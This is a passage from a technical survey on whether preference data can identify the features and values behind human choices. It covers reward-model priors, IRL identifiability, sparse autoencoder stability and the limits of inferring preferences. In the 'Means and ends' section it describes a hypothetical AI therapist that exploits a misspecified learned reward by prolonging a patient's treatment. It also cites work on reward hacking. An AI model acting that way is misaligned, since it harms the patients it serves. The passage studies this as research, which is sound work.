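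A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no reward model for language models with a prior over an unlimited number of features, but it was too narrow to establish that none exists. It did find Bayesian reward models with other kinds of uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) extends the BTL model by making both the representation of each answer and the final weights random. This captures uncertainty about the strength and weight of each factor, but not necessarily about the number of factors. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses examples of other choices to infer a distribution over the probability that one answer beats another, not over the features behind the comparison.

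Statisticians still use the IBP elsewhere. For example, *An Infinite BART model* (2025) uses the three-parameter version as a prior in a regression model. Computation is probably one obstacle to using the IBP on preference data. With 100,000 pairs and 32 features, a standard Gibbs sampler would redraw 3.2 million entries in every round, whereas an autoencoder can learn its dictionary from small batches of pairs.

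## Can the true features be identified from choices?

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. A learner cannot distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same data, however much data it collects. The sampler of Görür and colleagues had this problem with the trips to Paris and Rome, where it represented one shared bonus as two separate features without changing any choice probability.

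Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the learner needs to know. Published results cover at least five things it might need to know, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Target | What the learner then knows | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice probabilities | How often people choose each option from the sets in the data | How they would choose in other situations |
| Reward, up to shift and scale | How large one difference in reward is compared with another | What makes an option better |
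| Subspace | Which combinations of properties the reward can depend on | Which combinations are single features |
| Individual features | Each feature separately, apart from its name and its place in the list | Whether changing a feature would change a choice |
| Causal effects | How choices change when one feature changes and nothing else does | – |

"Up to shift and scale" means that reward functions count as the same if they differ only by an added constant or a positive multiplier. The subspace is the set of all weighted sums of the features. "Formality" and "warmth" span the same subspace as "formality plus warmth" and "formality minus warmth", so a learner could know the subspace and still not know which pair describes the person. The order is not strict, because an experimenter who can vary one named feature can measure its effect without finding the others.

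### One bonus or two

Suppose that trips to Paris and Rome each have a feature for the city, and that each trip also comes in a version with a bonus. In one feature table, the two bonus trips share a single bonus feature. In the other, each has a bonus feature of its own. All bonus features have a weight of 1. Elimination by aspects (EBA) then gives these probabilities:

| Choice | Cities worth 1 and 1: shared bonus | Separate bonuses | Paris worth 2, Rome 1: shared bonus | Separate bonuses |
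|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris over Rome | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Paris with bonus over Paris | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris with bonus over Rome | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Rome with bonus over Paris | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Paris with bonus over Rome with bonus | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.600 |

When the cities are worth the same, the two tables give the same predictions for every pair. When Paris is worth 2 and Rome 1, their predictions differ for the choice between the two trips with a bonus. A shared bonus cancels, so the comparison is 2 against 1, whereas separate bonuses are counted, which makes it 3 against 2.

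Görür and colleagues simulated equally attractive cities, so no number of paired choices could have shown that the bonus was shared. The prior therefore determined the result, and it favoured two features. In the sampled tables, the model represented the bonus with small weights on the fixed features it gives the two bonus trips. A shared bonus would have required an extra column, which multiplies the table's prior probability by 1/6 if $\alpha = 2$.

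The two tables can be distinguished if the cities are unequal, but this may take more data than is realistic. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, the odds typically reach 20 to 1 in favour of the true table after about 320 choices between the two bonus trips. With a bonus of only 0.01, this takes about a million choices.

A third option can help even when the cities are equal. Suppose there is also a trip to Vienna that is worth 1 and has no bonus. The two tables still agree on every pair. But when people choose among Vienna and the two bonus trips, they pick Vienna with probability 1/4 if those trips share one bonus and 1/5 if each has its own.

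A researcher should therefore list the feature tables that still fit the observed choices and look for a question for which they predict different choices. Repeating questions for which the predictions match only makes those predictions more precise.

Separating the tables also depends on assuming EBA. In a linear reward, Paris with the bonus is worth 3 and Rome with the bonus is worth 2 under either table. The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model then predicts a probability of 0.731 for choosing Paris under both tables, and no choice among these trips could separate them. If people do not choose by elimination, a rate of 0.6 between the bonus trips is not evidence of two bonuses.

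### Is prediction enough?

Görür and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because their aim is "inferring the choice probabilities, not the 'true' features". A sampler can move freely among equivalent tables, and averaging over them does not harm the predictions.

This is a good defence as long as the model only has to predict choices among the same options, but it fails for a learner that has to act in new situations. Suppose a travel agent who has seen only the equal cities considers a Paris trip that includes both agencies' bonuses. The agent's data fit two possibilities equally well. If both agencies offer a free breakfast, the bonus is one feature and the second breakfast adds nothing, so EBA gives the new trip a 0.5 probability of being chosen over the old one. If one agency offers breakfast and the other a museum pass, there are two features, and EBA predicts that the traveller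 always chooses the trip with both.

An agent that keeps only the most probable table would confidently pay for a worthless second breakfast or leave out the museum pass. If it kept both tables in its posterior, it would at least know that it has to ask.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this comparison in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between paths, they work out which changes to a reward function would leave even unlimited data the same, then ask which of these changes would affect the task the reward is for. An ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome on the task. The ambiguity about the bonus is harmless for predicting choices between known trips, but not for designing new ones.

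### Behaviour that fits two rewards

The second target, the reward up to shift and scale, already cannot be identified in much of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In the earlier example of a driver at a junction, the left road has a reward of 1, and the right road has none but leads to a place with a reward of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning right is worth 1.62. It would also be worth 1.62 if the right road had a reward of 1.8 and the place at its end had none. The driver behaves identically at the junction under both rewards.

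This is an instance of a general transformation called potential shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{present state})$$

to the reward of every step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The additions cancel along any path except for a term that depends on the starting state, so the best way to act stays the same. In the example, $\Phi$ is 2 at the place on the right and 0 everywhere else.

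The two rewards stop being equivalent when the situation changes. These are the probabilities of turning right in Ramachandran and Amir's model with $\eta = 1$:

| Situation | Reward of 2 at the end of the road | Reward of 1.8 on the road itself |
|---|---|---|
| Original junction, discount factor 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Same junction, discount factor 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Right road no longer reaches the place, discount factor 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

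A learner with the wrong reward would send a car down the dead end. The table also shows how to prevent this. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that the reward can be recovered up to a constant if the learner observes behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The result covers entropy-regularised behaviour, in which a person chooses actions with probabilities that depend on the actions' values, much as in Ramachandran and Amir's formula. An expert who always takes the best action would reveal less about the reward.

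Not every pair of environments is "sufficiently different". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which two environments are not enough. Suppose shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment gives the same reward as shaping it with another potential in the second. Then the true reward and the shaped one both fit the behaviour in both environments. For the driver, roadworks on the left road would create a new environment but would not help distinguish the two candidate rewards, because they differ only on the right.

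*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same setting as two experts acting in two environments. Both experts must have the same reward, which is a strong assumption for two real drivers. If their rewards differ as well as their environments, a learner may attribute a difference in their behavior to the wrong cause.

A learner can identify rewards much better when it can choose the environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates ambiguity that comes from how rewards are written down, which it considers superficial, from ambiguity that comes from too few experiments. If the learner can observe the person in any environment, the paper's algorithm removes the second kind, using a number of environments that grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$ for $d$ states and an error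 of $\epsilon$. For the more realistic case in which only some environments are possible, the paper gives a greedy method that picks the next environment to shrink the set of rewards that still fit the observations. Such a search might also have exposed the irrelevant colour in Choi and Kim's learned reward.

None of this identifies the features. Even if a learner knows the exact reward of every state, many combinations of a feature table $\Phi$ and a list of weights $w$ give those same rewards as $\Phi w$.

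### What a third option reveals

Differences between people carry some information about features, but paired choices can fail to reveal it. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study a probit model, in which the utilities of the $n$ options vary across choices and follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariances describe which options people tend to like together. For example, a person who likes Lisbon may be more likely to like Naples.

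With three or more options, paired choices provably cannot determine the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, even after fixing the shift and scale, because infinitely many combinations of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ produce the same choice rates. In the simplest case, all the means are equal, so each option in a pair is chosen half the time whatever the covariances are.

Choices among three options remove the ambiguity. Suppose the utilities of trips to Lisbon, Naples and Vienna have equal means and variances. If the utilities are independent, people choose each trip a third of the time. If those of Lisbon and Naples have a correlation of 0.9, people choose Vienna 45 per cent of the time and the other two 27.5 per cent each, because a person who dislikes one seaside trip usually dislikes both. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the best-of-three rates determine $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for any number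 of options $n$, apart from shift and scale. The number of triples their estimator uses grows roughly with $n^2$, while the number of possible triples grows with $n^3$.

The impossibility result applies when the data give only a separate choice rate for each pair. If the same person compares all three pairs of trips, and their utilities don't change between comparisons, their answers give a ranking, which contains the missing information. A dataset that records who made each choice can therefore be more informative than one with the same number of anonymous comparisons.

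Covariances lead to the third target, the subspace. Let $F$ be the feature table, and suppose that people share the features but differ in their weights, with covariance $V$. The covariance of their utilities is then

$$\Sigma = F V F^{\top}$$

Apart from the common shift, $\Sigma$ determines the subspace that the columns of $F$ span, but not the columns themselves, because mixing them and adjusting $V$ to compensate gives the same $\Sigma$. Restricting $F$ to ones and zeros, as the Indian buffet process (IBP) does, rules out most mixtures but not all. For example, if no trip is both by the sea and in the mountains, the columns "sea" and "sea or mountains" are binary and span the same subspace as "sea" and "mountains".

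The theorem assumes that utilities vary in every direction except a common shift, so it does not apply to a population whose tastes differ only on a few features.

Other questions fill other gaps. Suppose that answer $i$ from a language model has a reward that varies between people with mean $r_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, independently of the other answers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on

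$$\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}$$

This ratio stays the same if every mean shifts by a constant or if all means and standard deviations double. Paired choices therefore cannot show whether an answer is good or merely better than a bad one. Fang and colleagues add two anchor questions, which ask whether a single answer exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84 per cent of people put an answer above the first and 50 per cent above the second. The only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

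In the experiments on preference data, the anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. These labels mathematically fix the level of the reward, but that level depends on the model that supplied them.

### The subspace that annotators share

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves two positive results about the subspace, both on separating the features people care about from spurious ones, such as answer length.

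The first theorem applies when a researcher can measure a surrogate, a variable that stands for the unwanted influence. Ng and colleagues call a hidden feature spurious if it is statistically dependent on the surrogate and bias-free if it is independent. They assume that the hidden features generate the text through an invertible function, so the text preserves all information about them. They also assume that the surrogate affects the spurious features strongly enough that the probability of any event involving them differs between at least two surrogate values. A learner can then recover the bias-free features up to an invertible transformation, which means it recovers all the information in them but may mix the features together.

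The definition of "spurious" makes this theorem less useful than it sounds. Thorough answers tend to be long, so if length is the surrogate, thoroughness depends on it and counts as spurious, even if people value thoroughness.

The second theorem requires no surrogate and relies on differences between annotators. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden features plus noise. In an example by Ng and colleagues, one annotator's reward depends on features 1 to 4 and another's on features 3 to 5, so they share features 3 and 4. The theorem states that a learner can recover the shared set up to an invertible transformation under these assumptions:

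- The distribution of each annotator's rewards determines the parameters of that distribution.
- The texts vary in as many independent directions as there are hidden features.
- The annotators' possible weights also span that many independent directions.
- Among annotators who rely on the same features, the weights do not all satisfy some exact linear relation.

If features 3 and 4 are accuracy and clarity, the learner might recover "accuracy plus clarity" and "accuracy minus clarity". These combinations are enough to train a reward model that ignores the other features, but the learner can't tell from them that accuracy and clarity are the two things people care about. The theorem also assumes that the annotators' rewards are known, so a learner with only paired choices would first have to resolve the ambiguities above.

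To interpret the shared features as the bias-free ones, Ng and colleagues also assume that every annotator cares about every bias-free feature and that no spurious feature influences every annotator. They explain that both assumptions are necessary because the data contain no trace of a feature nobody responds to, and nothing distinguishes a bias that affects everyone from a genuine preference. If all the annotators preferred long answers, for example, that preference would count as a real value. A drawback of the first assumption is that a learner that keeps only what everyone shares would discard a concern for animal welfare held by just one annotator.

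*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) pursues the same separation through training. An encoder splits a language model's embedding of each answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and only the causal part feeds the reward. A second network learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the encoder learns to make it fail. A decoder has to rebuild the original embedding from both parts, so the encoder cannot just discard information.

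In tests on mathematics and dialogue, this made reward models more accurate and less sensitive to length and flattery. It is less clear why the method should put each feature in the correct part. If annotators' choices track length in the training data, the second network could use length to predict them. Training would then encourage the encoder to move length out of the non-causal part, even though it belongs there. A separate penalty on the information in the causal part discourages this. Without assumptions like those of Ng and colleagues, preference data alone are not enough to distinguish biases from values when both predict choices.

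### Does the number of features mean anything?

The infinite model used 30 to 50 features for nine celebrities. Such a number is a sensible estimate of how many things people care about only if the posterior concentrates on the true number as the data grow, a property called consistency.

Dirichlet process mixtures, which assign each data point to one cluster, fail to recover the true number of clusters even in a simple case. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, fit a mixture of normal clusters with the correct variance to data from a single standard normal distribution. They prove that the posterior probability of one cluster approaches 0 as the amount of data grows, when it should approach 1.

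A rough calculation shows why. The partitions that split off a small group of $k$ points together have prior odds of about $\alpha/k$ against a single cluster containing all $n$ points, however large $n$ is. The data do not reduce these odds, because the likelihood ratio for giving a group its own cluster averages 1 over all groups of the same size. With $\alpha = 1$, the odds are 1 for splitting off a single point, 1/2 for a pair and 1/3 for a triple. The sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit as larger groups become possible, so the probability of a single cluster shrinks to zero.

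*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) extends the result to a related family of priors and to most common types of cluster. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) proves it for the even broader class of Gibbs-type process mixtures. That paper also discusses remedies, including merging the extra small clusters after fitting and putting a suitable prior on the concentration parameter.

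Another remedy is to assume a finite but unknown number of clusters and put a prior on that number. According to *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), Nobile showed in 1994 that such mixtures find the true number if the clusters have a continuous distribution and the mixture is identifiable. The same paper cautions that nobody knows how fast the Dirichlet posterior goes wrong, so the choice of $\alpha$ may matter more than the inconsistency for a dataset of ordinary size.

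*Posterior Contraction Rates of the Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Processes* (2013) gives an encouraging result about the IBP's feature table. It considers a model in which each row of the table $Z$ comes with $p$ measurements, and proves that the posterior concentrates around the true similarity matrix $ZZ^{\top}$, whose entries count the features that two rows share. The proof requires $p$ to grow faster than the number of rows times the square of the number of features. But the similarity matrix does not determine the number of features. For example, three trips could each have two features, with every pair sharing exactly one. The table has three features if each pair shares a different one, but four if all three trips share the same one and each also has one of its own.

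*Posterior Contraction Rate of Sparse Latent Feature Models with Application to Proteomics* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) proves that, under a sparsity condition, the posterior converges to the true feature matrix itself. Even then, whether the number of columns converges depends on how one measures the distance between matrices, because an extra column with a single 1 changes only one entry.

Their application uses protein measurements, which describe each row directly. Choices provide much less information per row, and the arithmetic of the Dirichlet example is a reason for caution. Under the IBP, the prior factor for an extra column shared by $m$ particular rows, summed over all sets of $m$ rows, is again $\alpha/m$. So if a dataset grows by adding options with a few choices about each, surplus features should accumulate much as surplus clusters do. This is only an analogy with the mixture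 proofs.

Collecting more choices about a fixed set of options is safer. It gradually rules out columns that would alter the choice probabilities, but not columns that leave them unchanged, such as a feature that every option has or a second copy of the bonus. The number of features in Görür and colleagues' model therefore depends partly on the prior and on the options in the study.

### Sparse autoencoders trained twice

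Researchers can directly test whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the same features each time by training two on the same data with different random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for three language models. They paired the two SAEs' features one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched by encoder or decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for those at right angles.

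Only 30 per cent of the features were shared for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 per cent for one with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these one-off features were easy to interpret, so a feature that is easy to interpret will not necessarily appear again in another autoencoder.

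The threshold of 0.7 is also rather low. If the directions for formality and warmth are at right angles, a "formality" feature in one dictionary and an equal mixture of formality and warmth in the other have a cosine similarity of 0.707, so they would count as the same feature.

Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per input, and rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders that used ReLU, an older activation function, with a penalty on the total strength of the features than for those that used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. The dictionaries in these experiments were at least a thousand times larger than the 32-feature dictionary that Movva and colleagues used for preference data, so the low agreement figures may not apply to it.

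Different training runs may choose different axes to describe the same space. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75 per cent, under a test that compares only decoder vectors and is looser than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or almost none.

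The unstable features were rarer and had much less effect on how well the autoencoder reconstructed its input. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings of words 39 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for stable features. But as a group, they spanned nearly the same subspace in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with known features, where the autoencoders found the right subspace but not the individual features in it. This is the difference between the third and fourth targets.

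More data helps somewhat. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on activations from 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). In the table for Gemma 2 2B, "same partner" means that the encoder and decoder vectors both pair a feature with the same feature in the reference. "Close match" also requires cosine similarities above 0.7.

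| Training tokens | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: close match | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Even with 5 million tokens, the autoencoders reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference did. This resembles the celebrity experiment, where good predictions did not come with recognisable features. Having the same partner means little unless the match is close. In one moderately similar pair, the first feature's description was about medical topics and its partner's was about mathematical expressions and code.

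These figures compare different amounts of data, not different starting values, so they do not show that two runs would agree if both had enough data. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on partial and full data converge under four conditions. One is that all the best solutions contain the same features, which is what needs to be shown. Another is that training finds a best solution, but Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many local optima where training can end up.

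### From features to causes

Finding a feature does not show that it influences anyone's choice. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) analyse preference data the way statisticians analyse medical treatments. The pair of answers is the treatment, the annotator's choice is the outcome, and the aim is to predict what the annotator would have chosen if the answers had been different.

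Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require that what determines which texts people see does not also determine what they prefer, so that associations in the data have a causal meaning. This often fails when the same people write the prompts and judge the answers. In their example, medical experts ask specialised questions and also like answers full of jargon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts choose the technical answer 80 per cent of the time, other people choose it 30 per cent of the time, and experts write 90 per cent of the specialised questions. The technical answer is then chosen for specialised questions at a rate of $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$. A reward model trained on these data would favour the technical answer even when a worried patient asks a specialised question, although the patient would choose it with probability 0.3. Recording who is an expert, or assigning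 prompts at random, would reveal the mistake.

A further requirement is that every relevant combination of texts could have occurred. This cannot realistically be met for whole texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about hidden features. Latent sufficiency means that a limited set of features captures everything about a text that affects its reward. Latent positivity means that every combination of these features can occur.

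If two features are perfectly correlated, latent positivity fails and no method can separate their effects. One example is a dataset in which answers on professional topics are always formal. The commuter's speed and safety had the same problem, and so would any method that looks only at the texts. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an autoencoder cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together without additional assumptions. A strong correlation is nearly as bad in practice. In a linear regression with two features whose correlation is 0.99, estimating either weight to a given precision takes about 50 times as much data as if they were uncorrelated.

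Stricter statistical tests do not solve this problem. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tests 512 features from a small language model for a link with the sentiment of film reviews. The test gives each feature an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own with the label, and it selects the features that clearly outperform their copies. It selected 129 features, with a target of at most 10 per cent false discoveries on average. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 per cent carry no relevant signal, but the method limits only false discoveries, so some of the rejected features may also carry signal. The selected features are also only associated with the label, so a feature for exclamation marks could pass the test even if removing the marks would leave every review just as positive.

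Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions when collecting preference data. For example, to find out whether people value a formal tone, a researcher could rewrite a formal answer informally and ask annotators to compare the two versions. This breaks the correlation between tone and topic, but if the rewrite is also shorter or friendlier, tone becomes correlated with length or friendliness instead. The researcher also has to suspect that tone matters before designing the comparison.

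## Do inferred features show which values matter?

Suppose a learner has recovered the features behind a person's choices, with the right weights. To conclude that these features are what the person values, one has to accept five premises:

1. The person has a stable set of features.
2. The person wants those features for their own sake, not as means to something else.
3. The learner's model of human error is right.
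4. A feature with a large weight is important to the person.
5. The observed choices cover everything that matters to the person.

Each premise can be false even if the features predict the observed choices well.

### Features that depend on context

Psychologists have used the same kind of prior to model how people form features. Austerweil and Griffiths (2013), in *A nonparametric bayesian framework for constructing flexible feature representations*, explain how people divide the objects they see into parts. In their account, the features depend on which other objects a person has seen, the categories the person has learned, and the order in which the objects appeared. An exchangeable prior like the Indian buffet process (IBP) cannot produce order effects by itself, so they add a model that learns features incrementally.

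Austerweil (2012), in *Constructing flexible feature representations using nonparametric Bayesian inference*, gives the example of macaroni, whose features include going well with tomato sauce in a kitchen and sticking to construction paper in an art class. He also describes a study in which Tversky asked people to divide four countries into two groups. People given Austria, Sweden, Hungary and Norway put the neutral countries, Austria and Sweden, together. When Poland replaced Norway, they grouped the countries by geography instead.

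A learner that ignores context can infer a preference that the person never has. Suppose a parent buys pasta for dinner half the time and for crafts the other half. Taste has a weight of 2 for dinner and 0 for crafts, so the parent picks the tastier of two otherwise equal packets with probability 0.88 for dinner and 0.5 for crafts. From the pooled rate of 0.69, the learner infers a weight of 0.8, which is too low for dinner and too high for crafts.

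A defender of the first premise can reply that the parent's values are stable and only the situation changes. Adding a composite feature, "tastes good and is for dinner", would fix the mistake if someone recorded what each packet was for. Tversky's result also fits this reply, because people may have already known about both neutrality and geography and changed only how much weight they gave each. Austerweil leaves open whether people in such cases create features or re-weight them.

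The evidence also bears only indirectly on values. Austerweil and Griffiths define a feature as a part of an object's image. Truman and Kutas (2024) point to a growing number of studies in which people's concepts also change with context and task. But someone whose concept of macaroni changes between the kitchen and the art class may care about their children equally in both places. The first premise is therefore plausible for a person's basic concerns, but much less plausible for the features a learner infers from one set of options.

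### Means and ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* begins with an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. A positive weight on a "vegetable" feature predicts Alice's choice in both cases.

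The paper proves that a standard reward learner can make this mistake even with unlimited data. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and take into account everything they expect to follow, while the learner assumes they consider only the immediate rewards. If the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state, apart from a constant.

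How much harm this does depends on the environment. The paper's main example is the earlier agent that can get stuck one step short of its goal. The agent leaves a common state with a small probability $\epsilon$ per attempt, reaches an intermediate state where it can stay or move on, and returns to the common state after the goal. The table uses $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a reward of 100 at the goal. Long-run values are relative to the common state and assume the agent acts optimally.

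| State | Reward | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state (means) | −1 | 97.1 |
| Goal (end) | 100 | 99.0 |

The intermediate state gives a negative reward, but its long-run value is nearly as high as the goal's because the goal is one step away. An agent that keeps moving earns 0.97 per step on average, while one that stays in the intermediate state earns −1, the worst possible average. Yet staying there is optimal under a learned reward made up of 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent long-run value. The paper's theorem is that any fixed share of long-run value, however small, leads to this worst outcome if the goal's reward is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

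The theorem covers only this three-state example, and the paper says that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. It predicts similar trouble wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat. For example, an AI therapist might learn from professional transcripts that it is good when a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for a minute. It could then keep asking for one-minute exercises and never cure the patient, since a cured patient would stop coming.

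One reply is that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) explains an action by its consequences. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood can attribute Alice's choice to a reward for health if the model includes the effect of vegetables on health and Alice's possibly mistaken beliefs about that effect. Methods that infer features from paired choices, such as those of Görür and colleagues or Movva and colleagues, do not model consequences, so their features may be means or ends. To find out which, a researcher would have to offer Alice ice cream that she believes is as healthy as vegetables.

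### Preferences and errors

A learner also has to decide which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to identify them.

They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The pair fits the observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function can fit any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Observing behaviour in more environments helped with the driver at the junction, but it does not help here, because a planner can specify what the person does in every environment.

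The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. But three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces $\pi$.
- The person wants to do exactly what $\pi$ prescribes at each moment, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
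- The person wants to avoid everything $\pi$ prescribes, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any pair of planner and reward function that fits must contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$, and these three contain hardly anything else. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's reward function from its negative.

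The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model has a small version of this problem. Suppose a traveller picks Lisbon over Vienna with probability 0.77. This could be because the sea has a weight of 1.2 and the traveller tends to pick the better trip, or because the sea has a weight of −1.2 and the traveller tends to pick the worse one. A sparse prior on features would not help, because both explanations use the same feature table. Researchers rule out the second by assuming that people tend to choose what they want, a sensible assumption that the choices themselves do not establish.

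There are several replies to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

Simplicity depends on the programming language, so the true pair could have the shortest description in a language designed for that purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but consider only languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short to write. Someone would already have to know the right answer to design a language with a special abbreviation for it.

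**A better measure of simplicity might exclude the absurd pairs.** Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as part of its complexity does not help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but not mixtures that use one pair in some situations and another elsewhere.

It is only a conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones. The evidence is that human biases involve many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that people disagree about what counts as irrational. Even if the conjecture is false, the true pair would at best tie with the absurd ones for simplicity.

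People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions and think a few of them, with enough data, might be sufficient.

Some researchers have built such assumptions into their models. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers a simulated agent's preferences together with its false beliefs and its tendency to overvalue the near future, and compares the results with the inferences people make from the same behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that errors can be useful because the way a person deviates from rationality carries information about the reward. A learner that wrongly assumes rationality can do worse than if it had kept its prior. These are good reasons to model human error carefully,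 but they do not refute the original argument. Each method starts with a researcher's list of possible errors, so the third premise is always partly an assumption.

### What a large weight means

In a hypothetical set of 100 trips, 50 have a direct flight and two include a bullfight. When two trips differ only in whether they include a bullfight, a traveller who opposes bullfighting chooses the trip without it 95 per cent of the time. In a BTL model, this gives bullfights a weight of −2.94. A direct flight has a weight of 0.5, so the traveller chooses it over an otherwise equal trip 62 per cent of the time.

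Judging by the weights, bullfights matter to the traveller about six times as much as direct flights. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of trips, only 196 contain exactly one trip with a bullfight, while 2,500 contain exactly one with a direct flight. Compared with guessing, knowing only about bullfights raises accuracy over all pairs by about 2 percentage points, and knowing only about direct flights raises it by about 6. But a researcher who ranks features by how much they improve predictions would conclude that the traveller cares more about flights.

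Weights are the better measure here because they describe what the traveller would give up, but they also depend on how consistently the traveller chooses. Someone with the same priorities who often clicks without reading would have smaller weights on everything, so a weight of 1 for one person and 3 for another does not show that the second cares more. Comparing the ratios of each person's weights avoids this problem, as long as the features have comparable units.

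A harder objection is that people may refuse to trade some values for any advantage. A weight of −2.94 implies that six advantages as large as a direct flight would persuade the traveller to take the trip with the bullfight. But a traveller who would refuse any offer might have made the same choices if nobody had ever offered that much. The fourth premise therefore holds for ordinary trade-offs within the range a learner has observed, but a learner should not extend it to offers far outside that range.

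### A rare but decisive feature

In the bullfight example, the learner already knew which trips had the feature. Now suppose it has to infer this under an IBP prior. It has worked out that one trip has a strongly disliked feature, but not yet whether a second trip does. Of the 99 trips other than the second, only the first has the feature, so the prior probability that the second has it is $1/100$, or odds of 1 to 99.

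Each time the traveller turns down the second trip for an otherwise equal one, the odds increase by a factor of $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$. After $n$ refusals, they are $1.9^n$ to 99.

| Refusals in a row | Probability that the second trip has the feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 7 | 47% |
| 8 | 63% |
| 12 | 96% |

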